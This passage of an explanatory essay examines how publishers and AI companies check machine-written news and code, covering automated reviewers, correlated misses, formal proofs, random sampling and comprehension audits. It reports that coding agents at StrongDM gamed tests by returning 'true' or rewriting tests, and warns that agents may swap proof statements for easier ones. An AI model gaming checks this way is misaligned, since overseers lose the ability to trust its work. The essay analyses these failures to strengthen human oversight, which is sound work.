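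A label that makes readers more suspicious isn't necessarily an improvement. Suppose that 95 in 100 unchecked articles are accurate, and that a label makes one in ten readers stop believing whatever they are reading. Readers would then wrongly doubt 19 accurate articles for every false one they rightly doubt. A label does more good if it leads people to check an important claim elsewhere before acting on it.

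Labels may also make as little difference to newspaper readers as they did to the Microsoft engineers who reviewed code, though newspaper readers may respond more strongly while such labels are rare. If readers ignore the labels, publishers have no reason to pay for editing in order to avoid them.

### Real editing or a signature

The main argument for the exemption is that it rewards publishers for checking machine-written articles. If all such articles needed a label, a newspaper that paid an editor to verify them would carry the same label as a website that verified nothing. The exemption also requires a named person or company to take responsibility for the text, so anyone harmed by an error knows whom to contact.

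The case against the exemption is that a publisher can claim it without doing the review. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter writing 50+ stories*, reports that one person appears to produce most of the business news site Quartz, at more than 50 stories a day. In an eight-hour day without breaks, that leaves less than ten minutes for each story. If checking a claim takes three minutes, the reporter could verify three claims per story, with almost no time for anything else. Colleagues may share the checking, and some short items contain little to verify, but one person working at that pace could not give every story the review the Commission describes.

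Small publishers with a high output have little financial incentive to check their articles. In the following example, all figures except the legal maximum are invented. A website with a yearly turnover of €5 million publishes 50 machine-written articles a day. Checking each one for half an hour takes 25 hours a day, which at €30 an hour costs about €274,000 a year. The maximum fine for small and medium-sized companies is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower, so this website would pay at most €150,000. Even if it received the maximum fine every year, it would save money by skipping the checks.

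The company could also comply cheaply by labelling everything. If pretending to check carries a one in ten chance of the maximum fine each year, it costs the company an average of €15,000 a year, or 0.3% of its turnover. The owner would be financially better off pretending if labels would lose the site more than that in revenue from readers and advertising.

Large publishers risk more, because their maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts. A group with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million, and its reputation could suffer too. The exemption is therefore most likely to reward real editing at large publishers, many of which already employ editors, and nominal sign-off at small sites that publish a great deal.

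How often violations are caught depends on national market surveillance authorities, which can investigate on their own initiative or after a complaint. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, expects these authorities' interpretation of the rules to matter a great deal. They will learn little from reading a publisher's written policy, since Mediahuis had a strict one.

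An authority could learn more from a small sample. It could pick ten unlabelled articles that a publisher admits were machine-written, ask who checked each one, and compare the draft with the published version. Most publishing software stores earlier versions and the times of changes. An accurate draft may need no changes, so identical versions don't show that nobody checked it, but fifty approvals in twenty minutes would be hard to explain if someone had read each article. The authority could also check a few facts and quotations against their sources. The exemption doesn't require perfection, and even a careful editor will miss some errors, as people did in the experiments with planted ones. But if the sources for several quotations don't exist, probably nobody tried to open them.

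Publishers that edit properly would benefit from keeping a short record of it, even though the code doesn't require one. One line per article, with the editor's name, the version approved and the sources the editor opened, would take perhaps a minute to write. Thousands of such lines are harder to fake than one, because they all have to match the publishing software's timestamps.

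## AI companies' own code: automated reviewers, proofs and audits

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. The companies use some of that code to train and test their next models. A fault in training code can be harder to correct than a false quotation in a newspaper, which an editor can fix in minutes. The company may have to train the model again, and it may never notice the fault.

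Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code, its coding agent, was released in February 2025. The figure counts lines in production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company considers it conservative because the tracing has gaps and other programs generated some of the remaining lines.

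In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's newest model as without AI, and Anthropic suspects that even this was too high. The eightfold figure is still the relevant one for reviewers, because they have to read the added code whether or not it is useful.

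Human code review has become a new bottleneck at the company. Anthropic explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that gives the effect of speeding up only one part of a process:

Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the total time that the sped-up part originally took, and s is how many times faster that part has become. Suppose writing a change originally took 60% of the time and reviewing it took 40%. If writing becomes eight times as fast and review stays the same, the whole process becomes 2.1 times as fast. Even if writing took no time, the process would be only 2.5 times as fast. A company that wants the full eightfold gain has to review eight times as fast or skip some of the reviewing.

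At Anthropic, an automated reviewer, also a Claude model, now reads every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge it. The report doesn't give the share of changes that a person also reads. Bodkin and colleagues cite a July post by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, which places Anthropic at a stage where people manage development only by exception. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

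### A third of the bugs that people missed

Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on old code changes. If it had reviewed every change at the time, it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. Engineers had missed all of these bugs, so this is a real gain.

The gain from the automated reviewer is smaller than the growth in output. Suppose people still catch the same share of faults as in 2024, and Claude's code has as many faults per line as human code. Anthropic's staff don't all agree about quality, but many consider the two roughly equal. Eight times as much code then means eight times as many faults get past people. The automated reviewer removes a third of these, so 5.3 times as many faults reach users as before. To bring the number back to its old level, the reviewer would have to catch seven out of every eight faults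 that people miss.

The one-third figure is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, which Anthropic doesn't give. Even a moderate number of false alarms can lead engineers to ignore a correct warning. The sample contains only bugs that caused an incident, so it leaves out defects that nobody has noticed yet and bugs that human reviewers caught. The automated reviewer might have missed many of the bugs that people caught, so the result supports adding it to human review but not replacing people with it.

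Applying the figure to current work raises another problem. Anthropic presents the result as Claude catching its engineers' mistakes, but Claude now writes most of the code, and a Claude reviewer may share the misunderstanding that led a Claude author to make a mistake. The 76% success rate that the report gives for the most open-ended coding tasks has a similar weakness, because a Claude model decided which sessions had succeeded.

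Outsiders could learn more if Anthropic published how many new bugs reach users and how many lines it merges each month, and how often engineers dismiss the reviewer's warnings. It presumably has all of these numbers.

### StrongDM's ban on human review

At He and colleagues' company, automated review gradually replaced human review. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, describes a three-person team at StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to companies' systems. The team started in July 2025, and its rules forbid people to write or review the code. Newman and colleagues place this approach at one end of the debate. Near the other end they put OWASP, a software security foundation whose guidelines require human review of every pull request.

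The StrongDM team first relied on ordinary tests, and its agents found ways to cheat. An agent could write code that simply returned "true", which satisfied a narrow test without doing the work. It could also rewrite a test that was stored with the code. The team therefore switched to scenarios, which describe what a user is trying to do from start to finish, and often keeps them outside the codebase. An AI model judges the results, and the team tracks what it calls satisfaction:

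Satisfaction = runs that probably satisfy the user / all runs through all scenarios

StrongDM's product works with services such as Slack and Okta, which manages logins. The team has working imitations of six such services and can run thousands of scenarios an hour against them without hitting the real services' usage limits. The team can also use them to test failures that would be dangerous to cause in a real system.

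Hidden scenarios are a good idea, even for teams that keep human review. They make cheating harder, but they don't make the checks independent of each other. If an agent misunderstands how Okta treats an expired login, and the same mistake is in both the product and the imitation of Okta, every scenario will pass but the product will fail when a customer uses it with the real Okta.

McCarthy gives no figures for defects or incidents, so outsiders can't tell how well this works. Willison (2026), a programmer who saw a demonstration, compares it to a "dark factory", where nobody looks at the code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that existing legal frameworks assume that somebody looked at the work. A company can still accept liability for code that nobody read, but customers who trust StrongDM with access to their systems might reasonably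 ask for more evidence than a satisfaction score.

The approach is also expensive. McCarthy advises spending at least $1,000 a day on AI use for each engineer, or about $250,000 over 250 working days. In most places, that would pay for another experienced engineer to read at least the riskiest code.

### Noisy comments and abandoned pull requests

Independent researchers have tested AI reviewers in two different ways. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined what happened to 3,109 of the agents' pull requests in AIDev, the dataset Yu and colleagues also used. It focused on 2,456 that received comments but no formal verdict. The table compares those on which only AI tools commented with those on which only people did.

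| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI reviewers | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers can't replace people. They may be right, but the merge rate is weak evidence. Maintainers usually comment on changes they care about, so the first row probably includes many pull requests that nobody wanted. Good reviewers also lower the merge rate by stopping bad changes.

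They also examined the 98 pull requests in the first row that projects closed without merging. They counted a comment as useful if it dealt with an issue such as a crash, a security flaw or a design problem, which they identified mostly by keywords. In 59 of the 98 (60.2%), no more than 30% of the comments were useful. They argue that the noise contributed to the pull requests being abandoned. But they didn't sort the comments on merged pull requests, which may have been just as noisy.

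A larger analysis they cite better supports the complaint about noise. Developers acted on 60% of human reviewers' comments, but on 0.9% to 19.2% of those from AI tools, depending on the tool. Most of these tools ran on older models than today's.

### Ninety patches that passed the tests

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) directly measured how often an AI reviewer accepts faulty code. The study used 90 agent-written patches for Django, a toolkit for building websites, all of which had passed the usual tests for the problem they were meant to solve. Stricter tests, followed by a check of each patch, showed that 55 were wrong and so, in effect, contained silent defects.

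In November 2026, three Claude models each reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. Opus 5.5 was the most capable of the three, followed by Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The models could read the codebase and run their own tests, but they had no internet access and couldn't see the official fix.

| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
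|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Opus, medium | 47% | 6% | $0.095 |
| Opus, high | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 65% | 6% | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, medium | 60% | 9% | $0.027 |
| Sonnet, high | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Haiku, low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Haiku, medium | 64% | 20% | $0.004 |
| Haiku, high | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

At its best, Opus caught 55% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.7. The programmers who judged assertions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment scored about 0.6. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, but a reviewer that scores 1.7 and costs 12 cents is clearly worth having.

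An AI reviewer is still a poor gate against bad code. About 17% of Django patches that pass the usual tests are wrong. If a project merged only those that Opus accepted at high effort, about 9% of the merged patches would still be wrong. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that uses an AI reviewer as a gate, so their conclusion that no setting makes a strong gate goes against their own interest.

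The reviewers may have been better than the table suggests, because some of the "wrong" patches may not have been wrong. An AI model later reviewed all 55 and judged that for 32 of them, the original request may not have asked for the behaviour that the stricter test checks. It found that the request clearly required that behaviour in only six cases, and Opus at medium or high effort accepted just one of those six. Six patches are too few for a reliable rate, and no person has repeated the model's assessment.

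The reviewer saw the defect in 111 of the 290 reviews where it accepted a wrong patch. A team that automatically merges whatever the reviewer accepts would miss these warnings, so it should at least hold back accepted patches whose review comments describe a concrete fault.

Django is also an unusual test because its code is public and the models were trained on a lot of it. Opus could often write out the official fix from memory, given only a description of the problem. It accepted 64% of the wrong patches at medium effort on problems where it had memorized the whole fix, compared with 27% where it had memorized only part. It may have compared patches with the memorized fix and checked less closely what the code did. Another possible explanation is that problems with well-known fixes are harder to review. If memorization caused the extra errors, the same model could do better on a company's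 private code.

### Checkers that miss the same errors

Since a review costs a few cents, the obvious remedy is to add a second reviewer. Suppose that two reviewers each miss 40% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If they always miss the same errors, both miss 40%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. The general formula is

Both miss = m₁ × m₂ + r × √(m₁ × (1 − m₁) × m₂ × (1 − m₂))

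where m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent. With two miss rates of 40% and a correlation of 0.5, both reviewers miss 28% of errors.

Shen and colleagues report results for an actual pair of reviewers on 55 wrong patches. Opus at medium effort missed 26 and Haiku at high effort missed 28. Both missed the same 21 patches, or 38%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 13. Adding Haiku therefore reduced the number of wrong patches that got through from 26 to 21, rather than to about 13.

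Asking the same model again helps even less. When the researchers repeated 20 of Opus's reviews at high effort, not one verdict changed.

Some of this overlap has causes other than the models' common origin. Some defects are hard for any reviewer to find, and a human would miss many of the same ones. If some of the patches labelled wrong were actually fine, two good reviewers should both accept them. A similar test with people and with models from several companies would show how much of the overlap comes from using one family of models.

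Many projects use the same AI product to write and review code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 GitHub pull requests in which an AI had reviewed an AI agent's work. In 84% of them, the product that wrote the code also reviewed it. The data don't show whether people also reviewed these pull requests, or how many errors the AI reviewers missed. Using a different product for review doesn't guarantee independence either, because both products can run on the same underlying model.

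### Proofs that a machine can check

A second check adds most when it works in a completely different way from the first. The best example is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property. The author writes the proof in a special language, and a fairly small program called a proof checker tests whether each step follows from the ones before. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it. It doesn't matter if the model makes things up in a proof, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again.

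Until recently, formally verifying software took experts years, so hardly any software was verified. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a joint project with the verification company Theorem.

The project began with existing fuzz tests, which run a library on enormous numbers of varied inputs to check for crashes but can't try every possible input. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes how Claude turned the tests into exact mathematical statements and then wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a library accepts outside input. A typical statement is that no input up to a certain size can make the program crash. A separate tool, Rocq, checked the proofs.

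No such proof exists for a library with a bug, so trying to find a proof can reveal the bug. Claude fixed the bugs found this way and then proved the corrected code. One of them, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, and ordinary testing had missed it for years.

Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* that the proofs run to 180 million lines. At 1,000 lines an hour, a person would need about 100 working years (180,000 hours) to read them. Nobody has to read them, because a valid proof of the right statement is good enough however ugly it is.

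### Reading the statement instead of the code

People still have to check that the proof is of the right statement. Suppose a company asks an agent to write a sorting function and prove that the output is always in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the company also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. Someone who reads only the words "proof accepted" would not notice that the second requirement was missing.

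The same applies to the 123 libraries. A proof that a program never crashes doesn't show that it does its job. The billing function in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment ignored refunds, yet it would have passed such a proof. Anthropic also stresses that each guarantee covers only the stated property, inputs and assumptions. The programs were single-threaded (they did one thing at a time) and ran within a mathematical model of Linux on one type of processor, RISC-V, which most servers and laptops don't use.

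An agent that can't prove a statement might also replace it with an easier one. gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, warns newcomers against trusting an AI-written proof just because the software accepts it, and suggests keeping the statements in a separate folder and using additional tools to confirm that the finished proofs establish exactly those statements. A person can then review a few pages and let the software check the rest.

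Computer-checked proofs save reviewers more work when the statement being proved is short. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with Claude, published a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has 17 million lines, but mathematicians had long agreed on what it needed to show. "Does that mean I understand it? Not yet," the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said in the Associated Press article *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). Kontorovich calls the computer far pickier than he is, but he still has to work through the argument himself to understand why the hypothesis is true.

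Very little software has a short, settled description of what it should do. Proofs suit security so well because requirements like "never writes outside its own memory" come close to that. A complete description of what a billing system should do, with every discount, refund and tax rule, could be as long as the program, and people can make mistakes in it too. For much of a company's code, writing and reviewing the description could take as much effort as reviewing the code.

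### What a clean sample shows

If a company can neither prove its code correct nor read all of it, it can read a random sample carefully. Suppose that a share p of all changes is faulty and that the inspector recognises every fault. The chance that n randomly chosen changes all turn out to be clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

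p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

The approximation is known as the rule of three. The last column below applies it to a company that merges 100,000 changes a year.

| Clean checks in a row | Failure rate could still be as high as | Faulty changes a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The sample size doesn't depend on the total number of changes, which makes this method attractive when output grows. A company that merges eight times as much code can still use 300 checks to establish that at most 1% of its changes are faulty, although 1% would then be eight times as many faulty changes.

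A 1% limit may be satisfactory for ordinary bugs, but it is nearly useless for rare disasters. If one change in 100,000 would expose customers' private data, a sample of 300 will almost certainly not include it. To show that such changes are no more common than that, the company would have to check 300,000 changes without finding one, which would take 150,000 hours at half an hour each. The company would do better to read every change to code that could cause a disaster, such as the code that controls access to data, and sample the rest.

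Inspectors also miss faults. If they find only a share d of them, the upper limit on the failure rate after n clean checks becomes 3 / (n × d). Dissanayake and colleagues' participants resolved 39% of silent defects. With d at 39%, 300 clean checks would show only that the failure rate is below about 2.6%. A company can measure d for its own inspectors by planting known defects among the changes they inspect.

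The limit applies only to the period and the agents that the sample covers, so the company has to start counting again when it switches to a new model.

### Asking people to explain the work

An Anthropic employee quoted in the company's June report described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". None of the checks described so far would detect that someone has lost track of their work in this way, because they all examine the code. Bodkin and colleagues, whose data on AI projects showed people writing fewer comments per line, propose comprehension audits to check whether the people responsible understand what they have approved.

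An independent auditor chooses a contribution, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change in how the company trains its models. A contribution may span hundreds of commits across many pull requests. The auditor studies it in private, then invites the people responsible to a meeting like a thesis defence, which lasts perhaps ninety minutes. The notice is too short for them to learn what they should already know. In the meeting, they may use AI tools to find and display parts of the work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. STOC's videos serve a similar purpose, but an auditor can ask a follow-up question when an answer sounds rehearsed.

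The team as a whole has to know the answers. At least one person must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves, and why the team made its main decisions. Good familiarity with the results is enough. Nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does internally, since experts in general can't yet.

A team can pass, pass on condition that it fills certain gaps, or fail. If it fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the contribution, including releases to its own staff, until the team has caught up. A department that fails repeatedly loses permission to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. Individuals face no penalty, and the company may not use the results in their performance reviews.

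The prospect of an audit could help as much as the audit itself. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

The auditors would choose some contributions at random and others because something looked wrong. If a share f of all contributions would fail an audit, n random audits have a 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ chance of finding at least one failure. A 99% chance requires 17 audits if a quarter of contributions would fail, and 90 if 5% would. The method is therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding, but poor at finding a single critical system that nobody understands, unless the auditors have a reason to look there.

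### What audits would cost

Bodkin and colleagues suggest a trial of 22 audits at one leading AI company. Two outside auditors would work full-time for about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours between them. The company's staff would spend about 150 hours, mostly in meetings, plus the time needed to train the auditors and set up their access. At about 45 auditor hours per audit, the 90 audits needed to detect a 5% failure rate would take about 4,100 hours. A large AI company could easily afford this. Finding auditors would be harder, because they need to know as much as the researchers they question, and most people with that knowledge already work for AI companies.

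Nobody has yet conducted a comprehension audit. The trial would show whether two auditors give the same grades, with a target of 90% agreement, and whether they can prepare in the time available. It is less likely to show whether audits work. If all 22 teams passed, either the staff understood their work or the questions were too easy, and the trial wouldn't show which. By the rule of three, 22 passes would also be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 13%.

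The auditors' independence is another weak point. There are only a few leading AI companies, and an outside auditor who fails one of them may not be invited back. Internal auditors could come under pressure just before a big release. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access similar to employees' access, but neither has promised to let them test its staff's understanding.

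Nor does understanding guarantee correct code, so a company would need tests, reviewers and proofs as well.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on how much of their research AI carries out, but according to Bodkin and colleagues, neither has proposed a level at which it would set limits. Their proposed audits would add a limit by letting a company produce as much as it liked only while its staff could still explain the parts an auditor picked out. That limit makes the plan hard to adopt voluntarily, because a company that pauses a release while its staff catch up gives its competitors time to get ahead. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want governments to make the audits compulsory once a trial has succeeded.
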